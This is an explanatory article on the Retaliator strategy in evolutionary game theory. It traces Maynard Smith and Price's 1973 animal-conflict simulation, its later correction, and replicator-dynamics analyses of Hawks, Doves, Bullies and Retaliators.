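# The Retaliator Strategy and Whether Conditional Cooperation Outperforms Hawks and Doves

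## The contest game and what it means to outperform

In evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread when their success depends on what others do, a Retaliator contests a resource peacefully until its opponent attacks, then fights back. John Maynard Smith and George Price named the strategy in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973). They compared it with a Hawk, which always attacks, and a Mouse, which never does and which most later writers call a Dove. They argued that natural selection acting on individuals would favour restraint backed by retaliation over all-out aggression.

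### Why armed animals hold back

The argument was meant to explain the old observation that animals often fight with restraint. Males of many snake species wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously, but when one turns away and exposes its flank, the other does not strike. The Arabian oryx has long horns that point backwards, so two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to fight. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of the study of animal behaviour, called such fighting "ritualised". Lorenz gave the example of a cichlid fish whose males fight in three main stages and can back out at each, according to a London Review of Books review of Maynard Smith's later book on the subject.

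This is odd because the winner of a fight between males gains mates, rank or territory, and so leaves more offspring than the loser. One would expect selection to produce the deadliest weapons available and a readiness to use them.

The older explanation was that animals hold back in fights because restraint is good for the species. Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1961), in *The Fighting Behavior of Animals*, described formal tournaments as a way for combat to serve its purpose without death or serious injury. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, took Julian Huxley's version to be the common view, which was that animals rarely use dangerous weapons in such fights because doing so "would militate against the survival of the species". But a snake that uses its fangs beats every rival that does not, so its genes spread even if the species suffers. Maynard Smith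 and Price did not rule out selection between whole groups, but they thought it effective only in rather special circumstances, which could not account for a pattern found in so many species. W. D. Hamilton had suggested that an overly aggressive animal may injure its own relatives, but this helps explain restraint only where contestants tend to be kin. None of this explained how holding back benefits the individual that does it.

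### Where the idea came from

Retaliation provides such a reason, and Maynard Smith credited the zoologist Valerius Geist with stressing its importance in 1966. Price reached the idea separately. According to *Birth of the first ESS* (2011), he sent a manuscript called "Antlers, Intraspecific Combat, and Altruism" to *Nature* in August 1968, and Maynard Smith refereed it. In a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *My first encounters with game theory, courtesy of George Price*, Maynard Smith remembered the manuscript as 50 pages long and written entirely in words. Price's point was that animals avoid escalating because the opponent might hit back. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, quotes Price as saying that *Nature* accepted the paper in February 1969 on the condition that he shorten it, but Price never resubmitted it.

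Maynard Smith went to Chicago for three months and taught himself enough game theory to check the argument. He recounted in Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory* that while there he worked out the formal conditions for a strategy to be stable, found that Price had been right about retaliation, and named the players Hawks and Doves, words in common use at the time because of the Vietnam War. According to Frank, the 1973 paper uses "Mouse" instead of "Dove" because Price, by then intensely religious, would not allow "dove" to be used this way. The division of credit seems fairly clear, since in Web of Stories' *Publishing a paper with George Price* Maynard Smith claimed the game theory and the definition of stability for himself and credited Price with the retaliation argument.

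A third man, J. S. Price (unrelated to George), also had half of the idea. In a 1969 paper on the evolution of depression, he observed that an individual does better by yielding when everyone else refuses to yield and by refusing when everyone else yields, which the Hawk–Dove game expresses in algebra.

### Hawks and Doves

Two animals compete for a resource. Let V be its value to the animal that gets it and C the cost of losing an escalated fight, both measured in offspring. A Hawk escalates until it wins or is too badly hurt to continue. A Dove displays, and retreats if the opponent escalates. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) gave the payoffs below, using D for the cost that most later authors write as C.

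| Payoff to | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Two Hawks are evenly matched, so each has a 50% chance of gaining V and a 50% chance of losing C. A Hawk takes the whole resource from a Dove, which leaves unhurt but with nothing. Two Doves settle the contest quickly, and each is equally likely to win.

Now suppose that a share p of the population are Hawks and that animals meet at random. The average payoffs are

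Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

Dove: (1 − p)V/2

Subtracting the second from the first gives the Hawk's advantage, (V − pC)/2. If V is smaller than C, Hawks increase when p is below V/C and decline when it is above, so the population settles at p = V/C. If V is larger than C, the advantage is positive at every value of p, and everyone ends up a Hawk.

If V = 2 and C = 4, a Hawk earns −1 against a Hawk and 2 against a Dove, while a Dove earns 0 against a Hawk and 1 against a Dove. The stable share of Hawks is then one half, at which both types average 0.5. If everyone were a Dove, the average would be 1. The 0.5 difference comes entirely from the quarter of meetings in which two Hawks face each other, since only those meetings cause injuries. More generally, the population's average payoff is (V − p²C)/2, where p is the share of Hawks, so it is highest when there are no Hawks. Selection does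 not produce an all-Dove population, because the first Hawk among Doves earns 2 while they earn 1.

The algebra of the mixture is the same whether half the animals are Hawks for life or every animal escalates in half of its contests.

The table's V/2 payoff for two Doves deserves some suspicion, because it holds only if peaceful rivals can settle who wins without losing much. Maynard Smith examined what happens when they can't, and can only wait each other out, losing more the longer they wait. The stable behaviour is then to wait for a random and highly variable period, and the expected payoff is zero because the two contestants together lose, on average, as much by waiting as the prize is worth. If zero replaces V/2 in the example, the stable share of Hawks rises from a half to two-thirds and the average payoff falls to zero. Any claim about the benefits of peaceful conduct, including a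 Retaliator's, therefore depends on the payoff for two Doves.

### Stability, strict and neutral

Classical game theory is used to work out what a reasonable player would do against another reasonable player. Applying it to animals does not require supposing that a deer reasons, because "natural selection replaces reason" (Maynard Smith, 1989, *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*). The aim is instead to find which behaviour would persist once most of the population had it.

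The answer is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, the concept first appeared in a 1972 chapter by Maynard Smith. Write E(I, J) for the payoff to strategy I against strategy J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I)

or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The two lines follow from which opponents a mutant meets. While J is rare, J-players meet almost only I-players, so the top line determines whether they do worse than the residents. If the two strategies do equally well against I, J can increase by chance until J-players begin to meet each other. From then on, how each strategy fares against J also matters.

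In the example with V = 2 and C = 4, escalating half the time passes the test in the second way. Hawks and Doves both earn 0.5 against this strategy, the same as it earns against itself. But it does better against each of them than they do against their own kind. It earns −0.5 against a Hawk, where another Hawk would earn −1, and 1.5 against a Dove, where another Dove would earn 1.

Some strategies fail the second test only because they tie with an alternative. A strategy is neutrally stable if no rare alternative does better than it, though some may do equally well and spread by chance. The difference between neutral stability and an ESS matters for Retaliators because Doves never attack and so never provoke them. The two behave identically together and earn the same V/2, whichever is common. Selection therefore doesn't remove the Doves, and a population in which many have accumulated is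 no longer well defended against Hawks.

Maynard Smith and Parker pointed out that an ESS is stable only against a specified list of alternatives. Adding a new strategy to the list can make a previously stable strategy unstable.

### Retaliating within a contest, and across contests

A Hawk or a Dove can choose its conduct before the contest begins. A Retaliator cannot, since it has to see what the opponent does, and so the contest must have more than one move. In the 1973 model two animals move alternately. At each move an animal may use conventional tactics, which rarely cause serious harm (wrestling, for a snake), or dangerous ones (fangs), or it may retreat and lose. This richer contest makes room for conditional strategies:

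- A Retaliator opens conventionally and stays conventional while the opponent does. If the opponent turns dangerous, it very probably replies in kind.
- A Bully opens with an attack and keeps attacking an opponent that stays peaceful. It drops to conventional tactics when the opponent fights back, and retreats if attacked again.
- A Prober-Retaliator behaves like a Retaliator except that now and then it attacks unprovoked. It presses on if the opponent stays peaceful and reverts to conventional tactics if the opponent hits back.

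These payoffs illustrate Price's argument. A Hawk that enters a population of Retaliators gets a real fight every time, worth −1 in the running example, while Retaliators settle contests with each other peacefully and get 1 each.

Retaliation in this game happens only within a single contest. The animals don't remember earlier contests, so a Retaliator injured by a Hawk will still open peacefully the next time it meets the same Hawk. Maynard Smith listed the effects of earlier contests with the same opponent among the most important complications his models left out.

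The word "repeated" usually refers to that omitted case, in which the same two players meet again and can remember earlier meetings. The key quantity is the continuation probability δ, the chance after each round that there will be another. With δ = 0.9, a pair plays ten rounds on average. A player can wait until the next meeting to retaliate, so the prospect of losing future peace deters an attacker, but only weakly if the pair is unlikely to meet again. Within a single contest, the attacker suffers retaliation immediately, and δ does not affect the deterrent.

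Most of the theory of repeated meetings uses a different game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. A player gets T for defecting on a cooperator, R when both cooperate, P when both defect and S for cooperating with a defector, with T > R > P > S. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer R to P. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Permanent retaliation, often called grim trigger, cooperates until the opponent first defects and never again. Like the Retaliator, both are forms of conditional cooperation, peaceful for as long as the other player is.

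The Retaliator's resemblance to tit-for-tat can mislead, because retaliation has different payoffs in the two games. When C exceeds V, fighting a Hawk is the worst outcome. With V = 2 and C = 4, a Retaliator that fights back expects −1, whereas it would have had 0 by retreating. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat gains immediately by defecting against a persistent defector, since it receives P instead of the lower S in that round. An inherited rule makes the Retaliator fight back despite the loss. A player that weighs each move afresh might retreat instead, and an opponent might anticipate this.

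When V is larger than C, the Hawk–Dove payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, V = 4 and C = 2 give T = 4, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.

### What "outperform" can mean

Whether a Retaliator outperforms Hawks and Doves depends on what one compares. At least five comparisons are in common use, and the ranking of Hawks and Doves varies among them even in the plain game with V = 2 and C = 4.

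| Sense of "outperform" | What one compares | Hawks and Doves, V = 2, C = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning a pairing | The two players' payoffs in the same contest | Hawk 2, Dove 0 |
| Earning more in a given population | Average payoffs against a stated mixture | With 40% Hawks: Hawk 0.8, Dove 0.6. With 60% Hawks: Hawk 0.2, Dove 0.4 |
| Invading when rare | A newcomer's payoff with that of the residents | A Hawk earns 2 among Doves earning 1. A Dove earns 0 among Hawks earning −1 |
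| Resisting invasion when common | The residents' payoff with that of every rare newcomer | All-Hawk and all-Dove populations both fail. Escalating half the time succeeds |
| Giving the population a higher payoff | Average payoffs across whole populations | All Doves 1, half Hawks 0.5, all Hawks −1 |

The Retaliator looks weak when strategies are compared in pairs. It never does better than a Dove or another Retaliator that it meets, and an even fight with a Hawk leaves both worse off than if they had never met. An all-Retaliator population earns the highest possible average payoff, V/2 per individual, but so does an all-Dove population. The Retaliator's claim to outperform the other strategies rests mainly on resisting invasion, because a population of Retaliators is as peaceful as one of Doves, but a Hawk does badly in it.

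Resisting invasion shows only that a strategy can persist once it is already common. A game may have more than one ESS, in which case the population's starting point determines which one it reaches. Maynard Smith and Parker compared this to ostriches, antelopes and kangaroos, which all move fast over open plains but have evolved quite different ways of doing it.

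## The 1973 simulation and its correction

Maynard Smith and Price simulated thousands of contests between pairs of animals on a computer to test whether selection on individuals could produce restrained fighting even in theory. They reported that Retaliator was an ESS, but it does not quite meet the formal definition they gave on the following page, because a Mouse (their name for the Dove) does exactly as well among Retaliators as a Retaliator does. A reply in *Nature* challenged the claim two years later.

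### The simulated contests

Each dangerous move in the simulation had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. A seriously injured animal always retreated, which ended the contest. All the animals had equal fighting ability and differed only in strategy.

The program also required rules that a verbal description of the strategies leaves open. A Mouse fled from an attack before being harmed. A Retaliator always hit back unless the attack had seriously injured it. A Prober-Retaliator did the same, but also attacked unprovoked 5% of the time when it made the first move or its opponent had just made a conventional one. If neither animal attacked, one of them gave up after a preset number of moves.

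Maynard Smith and Price printed one contest between two Prober-Retaliators. Both animals used conventional tactics for eleven moves. Then one attacked, the other hit back, and they returned to conventional tactics. On its twentieth move the same animal attacked again and its opponent retreated, presumably injured.

Winning was worth 60 points and a serious injury −100. Each dangerous move that did not cause a serious injury left a scratch, worth −2. Any animal that avoided serious injury also received a bonus for saving time and energy, ranging from 0 for a contest of the maximum length to 20 for a very short one. Retreating unhurt carried no penalty. In the notation of the Hawk–Dove game, V is therefore 60 and C is 100.

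Five strategies make fifteen pairings, counting each strategy against itself, and the computer ran 2,000 contests for each. The table gives each row strategy's average payoff against each column strategy.

| Payoff to | against Hawk | against Mouse | against Bully | against Retaliator | against Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −19.5 | 80.0 | 74.6 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| Mouse | 19.5 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
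| Bully | 4.9 | 80.0 | 41.5 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 29.0 | 57.1 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

Some of these numbers are easy to reconstruct. Two Hawks fight until one is seriously injured, which takes ten blows on average. The other nine blows leave scratches, and each animal loses an average of 9 points to them. The winner gets 60 and most of the time bonus, say 19, while the loser gets −100. A Hawk therefore averages (60 + 19 − 100)/2 − 9, or −19.5. When a Mouse meets a Hawk, the Mouse leaves at once with nearly the whole time bonus, and the Hawk gets both the prize and the bonus. Two Retaliators take the maximum time, get no bonus and each win about half the time, so they average close to 30.

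The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. The winner and the loser of a fight end up about 180 points apart, so an average over 2,000 fights can easily be off by two points. An error that size hardly matters when Hawk scores −18.1 and Retaliator 29.0 against the same opponent, but some of the comparisons below depend on gaps of one or two points.

### How to test a strategy for stability

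When nearly everyone in a population is a Hawk, almost every opponent is a Hawk, so only the Hawk column matters. Hawk is stable only if its own entry is the highest in that column. But against a Hawk, another Hawk earns −19.5, while a Bully earns 4.9 and a Mouse 19.5. Bullies and Mice would both spread, so Hawk is not an ESS.

Retaliator has the lowest payoff of any strategy against Hawk, −22.3. It opens peacefully, which lets the Hawk strike first, and then it fights back. A few Retaliators among Hawks would therefore do worse than the Hawks. Retaliation protects a population in which it is already common, but the simulation gives no reason to expect it to become common in a population of Hawks.

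Populations of Mice and of Bullies fail the same test. Mice earn 29.0 against each other, but a Hawk or a Bully earns 80.0 against them and a Prober-Retaliator earns 56.7. Bullies earn 41.5 against each other, but a Hawk earns 74.6 against them, and both kinds of retaliator also earn more than 41.5.

Bullies average 41.5 in a population of their own, well above the 29.0 that Retaliators earn in theirs. When two Bullies meet, one attacks, the other backs down, and usually both collect most of the time bonus, so together they average 83 points per contest. Two Retaliators go through the full routine of conventional moves and together average 58. If their contests were as short as the Bullies', Retaliators would average close to 50, more than Bullies do. In the simple Hawk–Dove game, an all-Retaliator population gets the highest possible average payoff, but that game does not penalize peaceful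 rivals for the time they spend. With the 1973 payoffs, Retaliators are safer than Bullies from invasion by Hawks, but their population has a lower average payoff.

In the Prober-Retaliator column, Retaliator earns 23.1 and Prober-Retaliator 21.9. Maynard Smith and Price called Prober-Retaliator "almost an ESS" because only Retaliator beat it, and only by 1.2 points. That gap is small enough for chance to have affected it, but there is a good reason for Retaliator to score higher, since an animal that makes an unprovoked attack on an opponent that always hits back loses more on average than it gains.

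### The tie between Mouse and Retaliator

Against Retaliators, Hawk earns −18.1, Bully 11.9 and Prober-Retaliator 26.9, all less than the 29.0 that Retaliators earn from each other. This is the strongest result in the simulation, and for Hawk and Bully the gap is far too large to be due to chance. But Mouse also earns 29.0, which Maynard Smith and Price acknowledged when they wrote that Retaliator was an ESS "since no other strategy does better, though Mouse does equally well".

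That follows from the rough definition at the start of their paper, which requires only that no mutant have higher fitness. The condition for ties comes in their formal definition, which they gave only when they turned to contests without injury, and Retaliator does not meet it. From the table,

Retaliator against Retaliator = 29.0 = Mouse against Retaliator

Retaliator against Mouse = 29.0 = Mouse against Mouse.

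For Retaliator to be an ESS, the second line would have to be an inequality, so Retaliator is only neutrally stable. More contests would not break the tie, since neither Retaliator nor Dove ever attacks first. In his 1974 paper, Maynard Smith restated the claim that retaliation is the ESS and the condition for ties, but he did not apply the condition to the claim.

Occasional Hawks would help Mice more than Retaliators. A Mouse escapes from a Hawk with 19.5 points, while a Retaliator stays to fight and averages −22.3, a difference of 41.8 points per meeting. Retaliators do better than Mice by 37.6 points against Bullies and by 5.9 against Prober-Retaliators. Maynard Smith and Price expected mutation to keep all the less successful strategies at a low frequency. If Hawks, Bullies and Prober-Retaliators were equally common, these differences would nearly cancel, leaving Retaliators with a very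 slight advantage over Mice. With somewhat more Hawks than Bullies, Mice would have the advantage.

### What happens as Mice accumulate

More Mice make life easier for anyone who attacks. Suppose that a share m of the population are Mice and nearly all the rest are Retaliators. The average payoffs are

Retaliator: 29.0(1 − m) + 29.0m = 29.0

Prober-Retaliator: 26.9(1 − m) + 56.7m = 26.9 + 29.8m

Prober-Retaliator does better when m is greater than 2.1/29.8, or about 7%. Maynard Smith and Price gave this figure for the share of Mice above which Prober-Retaliator would replace Retaliator as the main type. The threshold is approximate, since changing the 2.1 gap by one point would move it to about 4% or 10%.

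The threshold also depends on which type is already common. If nearly everyone who is not a Mouse is a Prober-Retaliator, the average payoff is 21.9 + 34.8m for Prober-Retaliator and 23.1 + 5.9m for Retaliator, so Prober-Retaliator does better as long as Mice make up more than about 4% of the population. Between 4% and 7%, whichever type is already common can keep the other out.

The other aggressors can spread only when Mice are much more common. A Bully among Retaliators and Mice earns 11.9 + 68.1m, which exceeds 29.0 once Mice reach about a quarter of the population. Mice would have to drift to 48% of the population before a Hawk gained an advantage, but Prober-Retaliators, which still fight back, would begin to spread much earlier. Prober-Retaliators would also put Mice at a disadvantage, since a Mouse earns 17.2 against one and a Retaliator earns 23.1.

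Selection cannot remove every Mouse, however. Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that young, old, sick and injured animals may behave like Mice whatever genes they carry. As long as such animals made up 10% of the population, the payoffs would favour occasional probing over pure retaliation. On this reading, the simulation supports restraint combined with a readiness to test for weakness, a less peaceful rule than the one the paper is usually cited for.

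### When Hawk wins

Maynard Smith and Price said that moderate changes to the numbers would not alter their general result, but they described two large changes that would.

One is a much deadlier weapon. They wrote that if a single dangerous move caused serious injury with probability 0.90 instead of 0.10, the "pre-emptive strike" would gain the advantage and Hawk would become an ESS. This is because a Retaliator always lets the Hawk strike first. If each blow seriously injures with probability q, the animal that strikes first wins with probability 1/(2 − q). At q = 0.10 this is 53%, so going first hardly helps. At q = 0.90 it is 91%, because the victim is rarely able to hit back. If we ignore scratches and give the winner the full time bonus, a Hawk among Retaliators would then earn about 64, more than twice what the Retaliators get from each other. On the same assumptions, Hawks could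 invade once q passed roughly 0.6.

Maynard Smith and Price's claim that an all-Hawk population would then be stable is less clear. Two Hawks with such weapons would average about −10, while a Mouse that always escaped before the first blow would still earn 19.5 and could spread. Hawk is an ESS in this case only if the weapon also hits animals that try to flee. That seems plausible for such a deadly weapon, but the simulation did not treat Mice that way. Maynard Smith and Price thought such species were probably rare anyway, since selection among relatives would oppose excessively dangerous weapons.

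The other change is to penalize retreat as heavily as injury, so that winning scores 60 and any loss scores −100. This would describe an animal that fights once in its life and reproduces only if it wins. A Mouse that runs from a Hawk now gets about −80 instead of 19.5. Fights between Hawks and Retaliators are unaffected, since they always ended in injury. But when two Retaliators settle a contest peacefully, the one that gives up now scores −100, and their average drops from 29.0 to −21.0. A Hawk among them averages −18.1 and spreads. In the Hawk column, Hawk's −19.5 becomes the best payoff, just ahead of Prober-Retaliator's −20.1 and Retaliator's −22.3. Those margins are thin, but the logic is sound, because an animal that loses as much by retreating as by being injured has no reason to let its opponent strike first.

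Both cases show that retaliation deters only if the victim of a first attack can usually hit back and an animal that backs down can still expect to reproduce. The authors' standard payoffs represent males that will have other chances to mate. For a long-lived species with many such chances, they suggested raising the penalty for injury to 500, which would lower the average payoff for two Hawks to about −220 and favour caution even more strongly.

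### Assumptions about peaceful contests

The simulation's preset limit on peaceful contests is a weakness that changing the payoffs does not fix. Two Retaliators stop when the number of moves runs out, and each is about equally likely to win. A mutant Retaliator that stayed one move longer than the others would win every peaceful contest and earn about 60 instead of 29.0. In the second half of the paper, Maynard Smith and Price used this argument to show that no fixed waiting time is stable for animals that cannot injure each other, but they did not apply it to their Retaliators.

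A year later Maynard Smith acknowledged that the case for retaliation assumed peaceful animals could settle a contest satisfactorily. He thought this assumption was reasonable for what he called tournaments, such as two deer pushing with locked antlers, because the larger, stronger and healthier animal wins, however patient its opponent is. The assumption is much less safe for displays, in which the animals do not touch and whichever continues longer wins.

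Contestants in tournaments, though, can differ in strength, which the simulation did not allow. Maynard Smith and Price expected that a real animal would learn about its opponent during the conventional stage. It would tend to attack if the opponent seemed weaker and leave early if the opponent seemed much stronger, so the same individual might act as a Prober-Retaliator in one contest and a Mouse in the next. Since playing Mouse works best against a Hawk, they also thought an animal would benefit from recognising and avoiding reckless opponents, and therefore from feigning rage itself.

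### The correction

Richard Dawkins brought the 1973 result to a general audience in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He wrote that Retaliator was the only evolutionarily stable strategy of the five and that Prober-Retaliator was nearly stable. But he saw that Doves could drift upwards in number in a population of Retaliators and give probing an advantage. He expected a mixture of Retaliators and Prober-Retaliators, perhaps oscillating gently along with a small minority of Doves.

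By then J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves had published their reply, *Logic of animal conflict* (1975), in *Nature*. Dawkins described it in the endnotes he added to the 1989 edition of his book, where he withdrew his statement about Retaliator and said he had repeated a mistake from the original paper. He criticized more strongly his own remark that Prober-Retaliator was nearly an ESS, because a strategy that is only nearly an ESS will be invaded. He wrote that Gale and Eaves simulated a whole population over many generations and found that the true ESS was a mixture of Hawks and Bullies, a result the 1973 payoffs support.

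Reading the table one column at a time could not have revealed this, because each column describes a population in which nearly everyone follows the same strategy. Neither Hawk nor Bully is stable alone, and the table has no column for a mixture of the two.

Maynard Smith and Price were right that a Hawk does badly among Retaliators, and their explanation of why still stands. But they were wrong to treat Retaliator as an ESS, and the simulation does not show that evolution would lead to retaliation from any starting point. Retaliators may never take over a population that begins with many Hawks and Bullies, and a population they have taken over can lose its protection if enough Mice accumulate.

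*Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies* (Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues, 1981) analysed the five strategies mathematically, with simplified payoffs, and reached a result more favourable to Retaliators. As long as the prize was worth more than the time wasted over it, selection led to a population of Retaliators. Mice could still drift in until the population became vulnerable to the aggressive strategies, after which the cycle might begin again. If the prize was worth less than the wasted time, the outcome was a stable mixture of Bullies and Retaliators that drift did not disrupt.

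The difference from Gale and Eaves's result probably arises from the payoff to a Retaliator against a Bully. Schuster and colleagues gave the Retaliator the whole prize with no deduction, the same as a Hawk. In the 1973 simulation, a Bully always struck a Retaliator first, and the Retaliator averaged 57.1 against it, while a Hawk averaged 74.6.

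## How the shares of Hawks, Doves and Retaliators change

Schuster and colleagues followed the share of each strategy over time, which is necessary to find out where a mixed population ends up. The outcome for Retaliators depends largely on small differences between them and the Doves.

### The replicator equation

Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker proposed the standard equation in 1978. Let f be a strategy's average payoff against the current population and φ the average payoff of everyone in it. If the strategy's share is x, then

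rate of change of x = x(f − φ).

A strategy with 10% of the population and a payoff 0.5 above the average therefore gains share at a rate of 0.05 per unit of time. A strategy with no players stays at zero, because the equation leaves out mutation.

In *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* (1980), the mathematician Zeeman assumed that each individual plays one fixed strategy, that its offspring play the same one, and that a higher payoff means more offspring. Maynard Smith had suggested that dividing the right-hand side of the equation by φ might sometimes be more realistic. Zeeman noted that this would change how fast a population evolves but not the path it takes.

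For the three strategies, Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary games under incompetence*, use these payoffs:

| Payoff to | against a Hawk | against a Dove | against a Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V | (V − C)/2 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 | V/2 |
| Retaliator | (V − C)/2 | V/2 | V/2 |

The table is kinder to Retaliators than the 1973 simulation was, because a Retaliator does as well against a Hawk as another Hawk does.

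### Doves among Retaliators

The Dove and Retaliator rows differ only in the first column. When V is below C, a Dove that runs from a Hawk gets 0, while a Retaliator that fights gets less than 0. Dove therefore "weakly dominates" Retaliator, which means that it never does worse and sometimes does better. If h is the share of Hawks, then

Dove's payoff − Retaliator's payoff = h(C − V)/2.

In the running example, with V = 2 and C = 4, this difference is h, the share of Hawks. Doves gain on Retaliators whenever there are any Hawks, and the two do equally well when there are none.

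This is a free-rider problem because everyone, including the Doves, benefits when retaliation keeps Hawks scarce, but only the Retaliators risk injury by fighting them.

How many free riders can the population carry? Let d and r be the shares of Doves and Retaliators. Then

Hawk's payoff − Retaliator's payoff = (dV − rC)/2.

Compared with a Retaliator, a Hawk gains V/2 each time it meets a Dove, since it takes the whole prize instead of half. It loses C/2 each time it meets a Retaliator. When Hawks are very rare, d and r add up to 1, so Hawks can invade once

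d > C/(V + C).

For V = 2 and C = 4, the threshold is two-thirds Doves. It rises with the cost of injury, so if C were 18, Retaliators could keep Hawks out of a population that was up to 90% Doves. In the 1973 simulation the threshold was 48%, partly because a Hawk that chased off a Mouse also got a bonus for saving time.

Retaliators cannot get started in the stable mixture of Hawks and Doves. When a share V/C of the population are Hawks, a rare Retaliator averages

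(V/C)(V − C)/2 + (1 − V/C)V/2 = 0,

whatever the values of V and C. The Hawks and Doves around it average 0.5 in the example. So this mixture is an attractor, and a population can also come to rest at any combination of Doves and Retaliators with too few Doves to let Hawks in.

### What repeated Hawk invasions do

The starting shares determine which of these outcomes a population reaches, and for this game one can work out the dividing line exactly. The ratio of two strategies' shares grows at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. With V = 2 and C = 4, the ratio d/r therefore grows at rate h, and h/r at rate d − 2r. Dividing one rate by the other removes time from the problem and gives the path

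h/r = d/r − 2 ln(d/r) + K,

where ln is the natural logarithm and K depends on the starting shares. Hawks die out if h/r falls to zero before Doves become twice as common as Retaliators. Otherwise the Hawks recover and the Retaliators disappear.

When a population starts with nine Retaliators for every Dove, Hawks die out if their starting share is below about 78%. If Doves and Retaliators start out equally common, the limit is 16%. A population that starts with a third of each strategy loses its Retaliators and ends up half Hawks and half Doves.

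Suppose that a population is 90% Retaliators and 10% Doves, and that Hawks occasionally appear and make up 1% of it. The Hawks injure Retaliators but not Doves before they die out, so each failed invasion raises the share of Doves. The increase is larger when there are more Doves, because the Hawks take longer to die out. One invasion raises the Dove share from 10% to about 10.05%, but it adds about half a percentage point at 50% Doves and 1.3 points at 60%.

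After roughly 275 such invasions, Doves make up about 63% of the population. The next group of Hawks also starts to decline, but so slowly that some remain when the Doves' share passes two-thirds. The Hawks then multiply, the Retaliators vanish, and the average payoff falls from 1 to 0.5.

Chance alone could also raise the number of Doves, much as unconditional cooperators can spread by chance among conditional ones in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But such drift favours neither Doves nor Retaliators, while Hawks always shift the balance towards Doves. The calculation leaves out mutation, which might offset the losses by steadily supplying new Retaliators.

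The outcome reverses when V is larger than C. The average payoff from a fight is then positive, so Retaliators do better by fighting back against Hawks than Doves do by running away. With V = 4 and C = 2, Hawks can invade once Doves exceed a third of the population, but their invasion now reduces the ratio of Doves to Retaliators. The Hawks eventually disappear, leaving Doves below a third. This is surprising because Hawks take over completely at these payoffs if Doves are their only rivals. The result assumes that a Retaliator fights as well as a Hawk despite letting the Hawk strike first.

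### What Bullies change

Hawks are not the only animals that would exploit Doves. In Schuster and colleagues' payoffs, a Bully takes the whole prize from a Dove and concedes the whole prize to a Retaliator. This gives Retaliators a benefit from fighting back that Doves do not share. If b is the share of Bullies,

Retaliator's payoff − Dove's payoff = bV − h(C − V)/2.

With V = 2 and C = 4, a Retaliator's average payoff exceeds a Dove's by 2b − h, where b and h are the shares of Bullies and Hawks. Retaliators therefore gain on Doves as long as there are more than half as many Bullies as Hawks.

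Bullies also tend to invade sooner than Hawks. Leaving aside the cost of time, a rare Bully in a population of Doves and Retaliators averages dV, while the residents average V/2. Bullies can therefore invade once Doves exceed one half of the population, whereas Hawks need Doves to exceed C/(V + C), which is more than one half when V is below C. Bullies reduce the share of Doves and increase that of Retaliators, then decline themselves because there are too few Doves to exploit. If Bullies appear often enough, Doves may never become common enough for Hawks to invade.

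Retaliators can spread again even after Hawks and Doves have taken over, if Bullies appear. A Bully in the half-and-half mixture earns nothing from Hawks and 2 from Doves, for an average of 1, twice what the Hawks and Doves get. Bullies replace the Doves, and the population becomes half Hawks and half Bullies. A Retaliator does as well as a Hawk against both of these, so a few Retaliators can persist. When they start meeting one another, they earn 1 from each meeting, while a Hawk earns −1 and a Bully 0 against a Retaliator, so the Retaliators' share grows.

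Schuster and colleagues included the cost of time and distinguished three cases by the value of the prize. They showed that no resting point contains more than three of the five 1973 strategies, so they could work out the long-run outcome from combinations of three. The table gives their illustrative numbers. The time cost is the total for both contestants in a long peaceful contest.

| Value of the prize | Prize, injury, time | Long-run outcome |
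|---|---|---|
| More than the cost of injury | 12, 10, 2 | Retaliators, with Mice able to drift in |
| Between the costs of time and injury | 6, 10, 2 | Retaliators, with Mice able to drift in |
| Less than the cost of time | 4, 10, 6 | A stable mixture of Bullies and Retaliators |

All the numerical examples that earlier writers had published, they noted, belong in the middle row.

The bottom row shows a mixture of Retaliators and Bullies. When two Retaliators meet, they share a prize of 4 and waste 6 between them, so each averages −1. A Bully that backs down from a Retaliator gets 0, so Bullies spread until they make up a third of the population, where both strategies average 2/3. Mice get nothing from Bullies and waste time with Retaliators, so they average −2/3 in this mixture and selection removes them.

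In Schuster and colleagues' model, Prober-Retaliator retreats if the other animal escalates first, whereas in the original 1973 simulation it hit back. Their version dies out in all three cases, but this is little evidence about how the 1973 version would do.

### A small edge for either side

The exact tie between Dove and Retaliator makes the outcome of the three-strategy game unusually sensitive to small changes in the payoffs. Zeeman called a game stable if such changes leave the overall pattern of evolution the same. He proved that a stable game has at most one resting point for each combination of strategies present in the population. But when there are only Doves and Retaliators, every mixture is a resting point, so this game is unstable.

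Suppose, for instance, that when the two meet peacefully a Retaliator gets 1.1 and a Dove 0.9, perhaps because a readiness to fight lets an animal hold out a little longer. Retaliator then satisfies the definition of an ESS outright, because Retaliators earn 1 from each other and every rare alternative earns less against them. Doves still suffer less from Hawks, but

Retaliator's payoff − Dove's payoff = 0.1(1 − h) − h,

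which is positive as long as Hawks make up less than one-eleventh of the population. Small Hawk invasions no longer accumulate, since selection removes the extra Doves after each one.

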